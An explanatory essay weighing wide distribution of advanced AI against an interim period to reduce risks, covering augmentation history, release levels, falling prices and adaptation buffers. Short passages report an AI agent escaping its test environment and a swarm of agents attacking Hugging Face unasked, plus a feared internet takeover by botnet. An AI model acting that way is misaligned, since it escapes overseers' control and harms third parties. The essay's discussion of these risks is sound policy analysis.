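# Wide distribution of advanced AI as a way to augment people, and whether to resolve the risks first

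## What wide distribution and an interim period mean

Wide distribution of advanced AI means letting nearly anyone use an AI system of a given capability, at a price most people can pay. Many people who build or study such systems eventually want this, because they expect it to make ordinary people much more capable. Some of them first want an interim period, when a capable system exists but only some people may use it while researchers and governments deal with its dangers. Others would skip the interim period, and still others would never distribute the most powerful systems.

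Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* gives a short version of the two-step view. Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His first step is to solve the alignment problem, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. He gives social media feeds as an example of failure, because they keep people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences against their long-term ones. His second step is to make superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

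He gives reasons for both. Hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day, so even a small misalignment can do a great deal of harm. In favor of wide access, he cites the economic stakes and his belief that society is resilient and learns quickly from its mistakes. He also expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity as machines take over the building of datacentres.

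In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the two steps conflict. If every system acts towards what humanity collectively wants, it is unclear how much freedom the individual user has left, or who decides what the collective wants. Altman's answer is that users should have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds", which society still has to set. That leaves a gap, because a guarantee against misalignment, where a system pursues aims nobody intended, does not settle what the system should do for a user who wants to harm someone else.

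### Augmenting people and replacing them

Augmentation roughly means using a machine to do, understand or decide more than before, with the person still directing the work. The idea is much older than ChatGPT. In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. The log covered only one person, as he admitted, but Licklider (1960) drew on it in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* to propose that machines do this work while people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

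Licklider contrasted augmentation with automation, in which the machine does the work in a person's place. He noted that in some large computer systems of his day, the remaining operators mainly did the tasks that engineers had found infeasible to automate. He also saw that a large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person, so he imagined a network of "thinking centers" whose many users would split the cost.

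*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) named the idea and defined it more fully as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and find solutions. In Engelbart's example, an architect working at a screen enters a slab floor and twelve-inch walls, and the computer redraws the building. Later it calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect still makes the design decisions. Engelbart listed artifacts, language, methods and training as the four means of augmentation. A company that sells access to an AI system supplies mostly the artifact, so how much a person gains from it also depends on the other three.

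Whether a system augments or automates depends partly on how people use it, and the balance can shift as machines improve. Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. Before that, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and machines would work together. He guessed that this partnership would be in use for perhaps 15 years, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. His interim is a period of partnership, not of restricted access. Thezvi points to chess, where for a brief period a human and a machine together beat the machine alone, but later the human added nothing. Chess has a fixed goal, so the comparison is weaker for work in which somebody must decide what is worth doing. But if the years of useful partnership are limited, a temporary restriction on access uses some of them up.

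### What there is to distribute

OpenAI's founders linked augmentation to wide distribution in their December 2015 announcement, but its wording differs between versions. In the text that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced*, AI is to be an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. The announcement that OpenAI (2015) now has online, under the original date, ends the sentence at "as possible". The change may well be old, since *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website that describes OpenAI as just announced, quotes the shorter form. The difference matters here because only the longer form makes safety a limit on how far distribution should go.

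A year later, the thing OpenAI wanted to spread had also changed. In its 2016 description to the US tax authority, OpenAI wanted to spread AI's *benefits* widely and evenly. Its 2024 description keeps only the aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Willison (2026) collects the descriptions from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

People can share in the benefits of AI without having access to it. A patient, for example, can take a drug discovered by an AI system that they cannot use. In this case, sharing the benefits without giving access may even be desirable. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues observe in *Democratising AI* that few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using a drug-discovery tool, while anyone who had it could repurpose it to find new toxins. For health or income, a share in the benefits may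 therefore be enough, but augmentation requires access, because people have to be able to use a system themselves to become more capable through it.

Seger and colleagues sort the calls for "democratising AI" into four kinds:

- **Use:** many people can use AI systems.
- **Development:** many people can help to design and build them.
- **Profits:** the money that AI companies earn reaches many people.
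- **Governance:** many people have influence over how AI is used, built and shared.

Wide distribution, as defined above, is the democratisation of use. It can happen without the other three kinds of democratisation. For example, a billion people can use a hosted chatbot while one company keeps the model, the revenue and the power to switch it off. Cheap access alone therefore does not meet Altman's condition of "not too concentrated".

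The four can also conflict. If the public had a real say, it might vote to restrict certain systems, as many countries restrict some medicines, and democratic governance would then mean less democratic use. Seger and colleagues give governance precedence in such a case because they think spreading access has no moral value of its own and gets its value from the wishes of the people it affects. Someone who sees access as a matter of individual liberty, as OpenAI's founders did when they invoked "the spirit of liberty", need not accept that ranking.

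### Levels of access

How far a system spreads also depends on how its developer releases it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels: fully closed, staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Three broader categories are mostly enough for discussing an interim period.

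| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What nobody can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Approved users, such as vetted security teams | Monitor use, cut users off, change or withdraw the model | Whatever approved users have already made or learned with it |
| General release | The public, through a hosted service with safeguards | The same, with far more users to watch | The same, across far more people |
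| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, including people who remove the safeguards | Publish a newer model | The model itself |

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and publishing them does not by itself make the model open source. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without the code used to train them. These limits hardly affect whether a release can be reversed, since the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

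A developer's ability to undo a release depends on who holds the model's weights. While the weights stay on its servers, the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor use and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this arrangement to the researcher Toby Shevlane, who called it structured access. Publishing the weights ends this arrangement, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises relying on measures that take effect before release or survive it. A licence is a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the terms prohibited it.

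*Beyond the Binary* also recommends a middle course for models above a safety threshold, in which only credentialed researchers may download the weights. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its LLaMA model to academics and others case by case. Seger and colleagues recount that the weights were on a public file-sharing network a week later. A capability can also spread without a leak. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that clones styles in generated images, and one person reproduced the technique on an openly available model within 11 days. A restricted release is therefore reversible only while the weights don't leak and nobody else rebuilds the capability.

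Models released irreversibly can be close to the best ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a test that OpenAI ran before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. This is only one test at one date, but it measured a dangerous capability.

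### The four choices in an interim period

A period of restricting a capable system is an interim period only if the people restricting it also declare that they intend to distribute it widely later. Interim periods can otherwise differ in almost every way, and four choices determine what each one involves.

A developer might withhold the whole model, only its weights, or a single capability, such as finding flaws in software. In the last case, the model is public but safeguards block that capability.

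A developer can withhold a system from everyone outside the company, or from everyone except a group with a special claim to it. Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier than everyone else, or in a stronger form. The restricted releases of 2026 relied on it.

The condition for ending an interim restriction may be a date, a test that the system or society must pass, or somebody's decision. Without such a condition, outsiders cannot tell a temporary restriction from a permanent one.

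*Who decides?* The candidates are the developer, a government, an international body, or the public through some democratic procedure.

Measured against these four, Altman's essay lacks detail. He gives an exit condition, solved alignment, but does not say who would certify it or who may use superintelligence in the meantime. Nor does he say that anyone would withhold a finished system; only the word "then" between his two steps implies an interim. Altman (2026) is more specific in *Our principles*. He wants truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, and OpenAI's usual method is to release each level of capability as it arrives and let society adjust, which he calls iterative deployment. But he expects "periods" in which OpenAI must work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious problems before going further, and he can imagine trading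 some of people's empowerment for more resilience.

In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026), who works at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, expects each new capability that can both help and harm to set off its own urgent effort to use it for good before attackers use it for harm. He expects these efforts to overlap. If he is right, the interim period will be a series of restrictions, one for each dangerous capability, while much of AI stays generally available.

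*Going further*, however, can mean either delaying release or slowing development. Delaying release leaves a finished system with its developer and whomever the developer approves, so insiders have an ability that outsiders lack until the release. Slowing development means that nobody has the more capable system yet. OpenAI slowed development in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Two months later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They want AI to maximise human empowerment, and they give that aim as their reason both to keep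 building and to set limits. Their proposal restricts what developers may build but not whether or when they release it, so a company could comply in full and still release every model the day it is ready, or keep every model to itself.

### Three positions

People who hold the two-step view want wide distribution but accept a limited interim period first. They think some dangers are easier to deal with while few people have the system, and that the restriction can be made to end.

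Advocates of wide release from the start doubt one or both of those claims. They think people learn what a technology does mainly by using it, and that a capability only a few hold is dangerous in itself. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, leaned this way in a 2015 interview quoted in *Should AI Be Open?*, where he said that having many AIs rather than a small number was probably good.

The remaining position is that the most capable systems should never go to everyone, no matter how long people prepare. *Should AI Be Open?* illustrates this worry with a parable in which well-meaning elites break the monopoly on atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building one. People who hold this position can still favour spreading the benefits of these systems, and many would leave weaker systems in general use.

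All three depend on the level of access in question. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) treats the choice between open and closed as a false dichotomy. A person can consistently want a model to be available to the public tomorrow and its weights never to be released.

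## The case that wide distribution is the cheapest way to make people more capable

People who want nearly everyone to have advanced AI, whether immediately or after an interim period, mostly give the same reasons. Together, these reasons form an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. More capable people are better off, and other people benefit from what they do.
2. AI makes people more capable at a lower cost, sooner and in larger numbers than any other means.
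3. The people who have a problem are usually the best at finding out what AI can do about it.
4. So nearly everyone should eventually have access to AI.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. If AI gave people cheap answers without making them more capable, spreading it would not augment them, however well they knew their own problems. The low price is fairly easy to document, but showing that AI makes people more capable takes trials. All three premises concern benefits, so the conclusion is limited to "eventually", and someone can accept every step and still want developers to deal with the dangers first.

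### Why small gains matter

In *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved all-round cognitive performance by 1 per cent. No single user would notice much. But if all of the world's 10 million scientists took it, science would speed up about as much as it would from adding 100,000 scientists. Engineers, schoolchildren and politicians could take it too.

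Bostrom's calculation assumes that scientific progress rises in proportion to total thinking ability. That would be wrong if slow experiments or scarce funding are what hold science back. Still, the calculation explains why advocates of wide distribution care so much about how many people AI reaches, since a gain too small to notice in one person can be large across millions.

Cognitive enhancement doesn't require a drug. *Smart Policy*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, counts the web and e-mail among the most powerful cognitive enhancements so far, and warns against fixating on biological methods when others may be more feasible. Chatbots fit easily into this wider category. But Bostrom's example would only justify giving AI to 10 million scientists. The case for giving it to the other eight billion people depends on how little that would cost, and on what they know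 that scientists and developers don't.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) summarises work by the research group Epoch AI on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests. One is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on it at an average cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

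Suppose someone asks 20 such questions every day, or 7,300 a year. They would pay $2,190 a year at the earlier price and about $3 at the later price.

Since 2023, the price of a given score on the five benchmarks has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). By Epoch AI's comparison, that is four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell, and 54 times as fast as the price of electricity fell over the century to 1973. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test, the level of performance and what the researchers counted as the price.

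The $3 buys an ability that was new in early 2025. A year's work from the newest agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) would cost more, since they can do far more and use far more computing. A score of 75 per cent means about 5 of the 20 daily answers would be wrong, and the user may not know which.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much smaller fall than 13-fold. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and adjusted them for the quality of the models. The adjusted index fell by 0.73 log points a year, which means that prices roughly halved each year. Some difference is to be expected, because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to which benchmarks are included. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data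 hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly rate by 0.49 log points.

Zhu's finding that most complicates the cheapness argument is that the buyer's price per completed task stopped falling. Providers charge by the token, a small chunk of text. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of each token fell. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because an old ability can become nearly free while buyers move to newer models that use more tokens. Giving everyone the abilities of early 2025 would therefore be very cheap, but keeping everyone at the frontier might not get cheaper.

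Some of the fall in prices may also be a subsidy from investors. Nils Lehr raised this possibility in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, noting that AI companies make large losses. If he is right, prices could rise when the subsidy ends, but electricity costs suggest that they need not rise far for simple uses. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours in 2025. Twenty queries a day would then use about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs 50 cents at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. An average query is probably easier than a PhD-level exam question, and electricity is only one of the costs, but the figure gives a rough idea of the floor that Altman expects prices to approach.

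### Embryo selection and other alternatives

Embryo selection, another way of making people more capable, has unusually detailed estimates. A clinic fertilises several of a couple's eggs outside the body (in vitro fertilisation, or IVF). A laboratory then reads each embryo's DNA to predict its traits, and the couple choose which one to implant.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add an average of 11.5 IQ points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their results, reports that they simulated 10 million couples and assumed that the IQs of a couple's possible children vary around the parents' average with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying 1.54 by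 7.5 gives their estimate. Returns diminish quickly, because the best of 100 is only 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, for a gain of about 19 points.

Those gains require a test that ranks the embryos perfectly, and no such test existed. With a weaker test, the gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the predicted and the real trait. The pseudonymous writer Gwern redid the estimate in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* with data from 2016 and 2017. Selecting from ten embryos could add at most 9 points, and the best genetic score then available would have added about 3. Many embryos also fail to survive freezing, to implant or to reach birth. Allowing for these losses, Gwern estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points for two groups of real IVF patients.

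Companies have screened embryos for hundreds of prospective parents so far and describe their predictions as reliable. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, disagrees, especially about IQ. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) quotes both sides and puts the price at up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. According to Live Science (2026), most Americans cannot afford it, and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover IVF. Gwern doubts that more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever go through IVF for this purpose.

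The main options compare roughly as follows. The costs of schooling, drugs and implants vary too much between countries and products for a single figure to be useful.

| Means | Cost per person | Time to effect | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | High, though governments often pay | Years | Most children, fewer adults | Hard to undo, and the gains outlast the payments |
| Drugs, such as caffeine and prescription stimulants | Usually low | Minutes to hours | Very wide for caffeine, narrower for prescriptions | The effect wears off |
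| Embryo selection | Up to $50,000, plus IVF | About 20 years, until the child is an adult | Hundreds of prospective parents so far | None, and the child has no say |
| Brain implants | Very high, because of the surgery | Months of surgery and training | Few people, mostly patients with severe disabilities | More surgery |
| Hosted AI | A few dollars a year for older abilities, far more for the newest agents | The same day | Hundreds of millions of people | A user can stop at any time, and the provider can withdraw it |

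AI is much cheaper than embryo screening and helps people much sooner. The $50,000 that one couple might spend on screening would pay for a year of the 20 daily science questions for about 17,000 people. Even at January 2025 prices, it would have covered 22 people. A child whose parents chose an embryo in 2026 will reach adulthood in the mid-2040s. That delay matters a good deal to those who think people should be biologically enhanced before anyone builds superintelligence.

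But the comparison mixes two kinds of gain. Schooling and embryo selection change what people can do unaided, whereas AI changes what they can do while they have it. A person who loses access to a hosted model immediately loses most of the gain, while someone who has learned to read keeps the skill. Dollars per IQ point therefore can't show which is the best investment. Embryo selection could also become much more powerful. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years from selection alone, and very large changes if scientists learn to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

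The drug that Bostrom imagined would be the closest rival to AI, but nobody has it. It would be cheap, fast and easy to stop taking, and it would work without a network connection. Caffeine and existing stimulants mostly help people stay alert or concentrate, rather than think better in general.

### What users know that developers don't

Low cost makes it possible for nearly everyone to have AI, and local knowledge is a reason for them to use it themselves rather than have experts use it on their behalf. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, and that no central planner can collect it. Knowledge of where AI would be useful seems to be scattered in the same way. A nurse knows which form wastes an hour of every shift, and a farmer knows which corner of the field floods. A developer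 who limits access to approved users has to guess in advance who will find valuable uses.

Altman similarly expects AI to become so easy to use that good ideas will be the scarce resource. That would favour the "idea guys" whom technical people in startups used to mock for having plans they couldn't build.

One objection is that a trial with a million varied users would probably uncover most of the common uses, and the developer could then build products around them without giving everyone access. This works less well for rare problems. If 2,000 of the world's eight billion people have a particular problem, a random sample of a million people would include 0.25 of them on average, so probably none. These people would need access themselves, unless someone thought to include them in the trial.

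A more serious limit is that people can know a problem well and still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. The nurse can see within a week whether a shorter form works, but a patient with a new symptom may have no way to check a diagnosis until it is too late. The argument from local knowledge is therefore strongest where users can test results easily and a mistake does little damage.

### Keeping a hold on employers and governments

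A separate reason for wide access is that it may protect people's influence. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people partly because they need people's labour and the taxes on it. Some oil-funded states neglect their citizens because their revenue doesn't depend on citizens' work. Drago and Laine fear that AI will have the same effect once it can replace most labour, which they call the intelligence curse.

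Part of Drago and Laine's answer is to spread AI that works best when a person directs it. As long as an accountant with AI does better work than the AI does alone, firms have a reason to hire accountants, and accountants have leverage in a dispute because they can withhold their work. The longer this lasts, the more time people have to acquire skills, savings and businesses, and to press as voters for stronger institutions. Drago and Laine don't expect it to last forever, but they hope that by the time human work is rarely competitive, ownership of AI will be spread widely enough for people to keep their influence through that ownership.

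However, employers can buy the same AI, and if everyone has it, it gives nobody a bargaining advantage. The accountant can still withhold knowledge of the client, judgement and responsibility for the result, but these are valuable only while the AI cannot supply them. Access to AI seems necessary for this kind of influence, but not sufficient.

A system that does a skilled job for $20,000 a year is a bargain for a company that would otherwise pay a salary, but few individuals could afford it. At prices like that, AI would mostly replace people before it augmented them. Drago and Laine recognise this danger and hope that cheap open models will force prices down. They also concede that AI may help the most talented people most, which would increase inequality even among those who remain useful.

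Workers whose value depends on a hosted model are vulnerable if the provider raises the price or cuts them off. Models that people run themselves offer some protection. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. It adds that billions of people could use models that run on a personal computer, an estimate that seems high given how many people own only a phone. But releasing open models reduces safety, because nobody can recall them.

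### Efficient by which measure

"Efficient" can mean the most help per dollar, per year or per person reached, and the case for AI is stronger on some of these measures than on others.

How much capability a dollar buys depends on whether the user's own costs count. In the $3 example, writing each question and reading the answer might take a minute, which adds up to about 120 hours a year. At a wage of $10 an hour, that time is worth about $1,200, or 400 times what the AI costs. A $100 phone that lasts four years adds $25 a year, before any charge for data. Once AI is this cheap, further price cuts hardly change the total cost of using it, and better answers or better training would help more.

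AI compares well with schooling over a single year because people can start using it at once. But keeping the gains may require paying for AI every year, while the gains from schooling can last a lifetime.

A low price per user reduces the need to predict who will benefit. Suppose only one user in ten gains anything. If access costs $2,190 per user, each person helped costs $21,900, and it would make sense to choose users carefully. If access costs $3, each person helped costs $30, and choosing users could easily cost more than giving access to all ten.

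Some gains exist only relative to rivals, and philosophers call goods of this kind positional. A job applicant who uses AI to write a better letter is more likely to get the job, but if every applicant does this, the employer still hires only one person. In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, Robert Sparrow discusses whether an "enhanced rat race" gives people reason to reject certain enhancements. He thinks the answer depends on how fast the technology improves, whether people can update the enhancements they have, how far the benefits are positional, and what the society is like.

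AI differs most from genetic enhancement in how easily it can be updated. People whose parents selected them as embryos in 2026 cannot switch to the better genes available in 2040, but an AI user gets a new model by opening the same app. Defenders of wide access can also point out that many gains are not positional. If a tenant uses AI to work out why the boiler keeps failing, no one else is worse off, and a scientist's discovery can help everyone. Where a gain is purely positional, wide access at least stops a few people from keeping the whole advantage, though everyone may still have to spend money just to stay level. That expense is trivial at $3 a year, but it might not be in a lawsuit where each side can always buy another thousand hours of work from the newest agents.

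Using AI still takes skill, a device and electricity, and the people with the least of these are often the ones advocates most want to help. The machine is only one of Engelbart's four means of augmentation, and Altman expects experts to remain much better than novices if they adopt the new tools. A defender can reply that AI can teach people to use it, and that talking to a machine takes less training than programming one, but this helps only people who have a phone and a signal. For someone without electricity, a solar panel may be a better first purchase than AI, and a child who can't read may benefit more from a teacher. Schooling appears in the table above partly as an alternative to AI, but it also determines how much a person can get out of AI.

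Computing capacity also limits how many people AI can reach, at least in the form of agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate from Epoch AI that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models, or about one for every four people in the world. The same chips can serve many more people through chatbots that answer occasional questions, so for now it is much easier to give everyone an adviser than a full-time assistant.

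### Access to AI as a right

In *To get AI right, it should be a right* (August 2025), OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, compared AI to electricity and clean water and argued that nobody should be shut out of modern life because they cannot afford it. He called for useful, free AI tools for everyone, training in schools and workplaces, enough data centres and energy, and the freedom for users to switch providers and take their data with them. OpenAI would benefit from much of this, including his proposals for faster planning approval for data centres and greater government use of AI.

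The right Lehane describes "does not mean unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems", so it allows an interim period for those systems, or even never releasing them to everyone. He says the AI people can use should keep getting better, but not how far it may lag behind the best. He also doesn't say who must provide it if companies stop offering free versions, which would end any right that depends on them.

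High initial prices already make most people wait for a new ability, even when nobody restricts it. A person who can spend $30 a year on the 20 daily science questions can pay about 0.4 cents a question. In January 2025, the price was 73 times that. If it had fallen steadily at Epoch AI's average rate, this person would have waited about 20 months, or about a year at the faster pace seen on this exam. A six-month interim restriction would therefore not have delayed their access, provided that the price kept falling during it.

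The price might not have fallen if the ability had been kept off the market. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest at the start, by 66 per cent a quarter, and by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later. One explanation they suggest is that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competition and better technology bring the price down. If competition causes most of the fall, a restriction that keeps the ability off the market also delays it, and the person with $30 a year has to wait for the restriction to end and then for the price to fall.

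## The case for resolving the risks first

Someone can agree that AI is the cheapest way to make people more capable and still want most people to wait for the most capable systems. The argument is that some of the harms AI could do are permanent, a release is hard and sometimes impossible to reverse, and defences take time to build. In the meantime, people would keep the AI they already have and benefit indirectly from the newer systems in many ways. A short delay should therefore do far less harm than it prevents.

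The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a delay prevents a loss only if somebody uses the time to remove a danger. Time also helps with some dangers much more than with others.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

If a developer holds back a harmless model for six months, it can correct the mistake by releasing the model, though users will have lost six months of better answers. If it publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it can't withdraw them, because anyone may have a copy. A hosted model is easier to withdraw because the developer can switch it off, but by then customers will depend on it and rivals may have trained their own models on its answers. Closing a user's account also wouldn't stop an epidemic that the user had already started.

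This asymmetry is a reason to take the reversible steps first. A developer can go from restricted release to general release and then to open weights, stopping if it finds a problem, but it can't start with open weights and restrict access later.

Waiting also does permanent harm. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants AI development to slow down. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recounts that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For patients in that position, a delay that holds up the cure is as irreversible as a premature release.

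Whether restricted access delays a cure depends on who has access. If medical researchers can use a new model while the public cannot, the restriction need not delay a drug at all. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a candidate drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulators. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity, so that companies can skip some animal tests once the predictions are good enough. If such reforms saved a year, patients would gain twice as much time as they would lose from a six-month restriction that did delay the drug.

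Advanced AI can augment people only if they have access to it. While a new model is temporarily withheld, people lose whatever advantage it has over the best model on general release. Those who couldn't have afforded it at first would have gone without it for a while anyway.

A rough calculation suggests how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose wide access to a system would do steady good for 50 years. A six-month delay gives up 1 per cent of that good, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the remaining benefit by more than about one percentage point. A five-year delay would have to lower the chance by about ten points, so an argument that justifies a six-month delay may not justify a five-year one. Bostrom has modelled this trade-off much more carefully.

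### What time can fix

To address misalignment, researchers need to find out whether a system pursues the aims its developers and users intended, even when it could get away with something else. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment.

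Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks a year or two is far too short. He estimates that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Both men think time helps, but their estimates are judgements because neither has a measure of how much alignment research a year produces.

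Restricting who can use a finished model does little about misalignment during development. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. A rule about which customers may use a model would not have stopped them, because they were running in OpenAI's own evaluation. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the delay has to come before a developer builds such a system, or at least before it runs thousands of copies. That makes the research harder, because researchers would learn the most from studying the most dangerous model.

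Some people will always want to misuse AI, so the aim has to be to limit the harm they can do. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) sets two conditions for an acceptable balance of power. No malicious individual should be able to harm thousands or millions of people easily, and individuals should still have broad access to the tools they use to express their freedom. He wants collective action against a small category of serious risks, kept as narrow as possible.

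Delaying a model's wide release helps most against misuse when defenders have a finite job, such as repairing the flaws that the model has found in widely used software. This is why developers sometimes give defenders access first. Delay helps much less if no good defence exists, because the model's abilities will be just as dangerous when it is released.

It is harder to say when a society would be ready. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei doubts that social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI is about to give people. His June essay makes more concrete suggestions, including better statistics on job losses, insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, and perhaps a basic income. He says Congress can take several years to act, so a six-month interim would probably end before most of these measures became law.

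Some preparation also requires people to use AI. In the same June essay, Amodei wants the whole world to experiment with AI in as many ways as possible, because that is how society will discover new kinds of jobs. Restricting a system gives legislators time to deal with dangers that tests have already revealed, but they can't prepare for effects that appear only once millions of people use it.

### Adaptation buffers

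Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, introduced the idea of an adaptation buffer in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. The buffer is the time between when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability and when many people can have that ability. At first, very few developers can build a comparable model, but costs fall, and the ability eventually becomes widely available whether or not the first developer releases its model. Toner argued that only very intrusive government controls could hold an ability back forever, and that governments should instead use the buffer to make society more resilient.

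Epoch AI estimates that the best open models for home use trail the frontier by a year or less, so the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability may be short. A company that holds back such an ability therefore can't keep it scarce for much longer than a year unless the developers of open models hold back too. Falling costs make wide distribution attractive, but they also shorten the time to prepare for it.

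Jamie Bernardi and colleagues sorted the possible preparations in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Some help to avoid a harmful use, some defend against it when someone attempts it, and others remedy the damage afterwards. Take the model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus:

- **Avoid:** the law punishes attempts, and suppliers check who is buying laboratory equipment. Fewer people try.
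- **Defend:** companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Someone who does try can't get the material.
- **Remedy:** health agencies test sewage for unusual viruses, and manufacturers keep spare capacity for vaccines. If the virus spreads, it kills fewer people.

These preparations take different amounts of time. Many DNA companies already screen their orders, so a legislature that moved quickly could probably require the rest to do so within a year. Building vaccine factories takes longer. Scientists can't develop the vaccine itself until they know the virus, and even for COVID-19, the first vaccines took about 11 months to go from the publication of the genome to authorisation. A one-year buffer would therefore help a good deal with screening and less with vaccines.

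A period of restricted access gives people time to prepare only if they know it has started. If a developer finds a dangerous ability and doesn't disclose it, competitors continue to catch up while health agencies and DNA companies do nothing. Restricted access therefore needs to be combined with early testing and disclosure.

### What the developers propose

Amodei's June 2026 proposal would mainly require an independent body to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in the United States. He wants to limit the government's power to these four risks and protect it against political favouritism.

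Anthropic previously supported only transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding security flaws, showed that the dangers were real. Regulators could reverse the release of a hosted model, much as they can ground a fleet of aircraft, but open-weight models would have to be tested before release.

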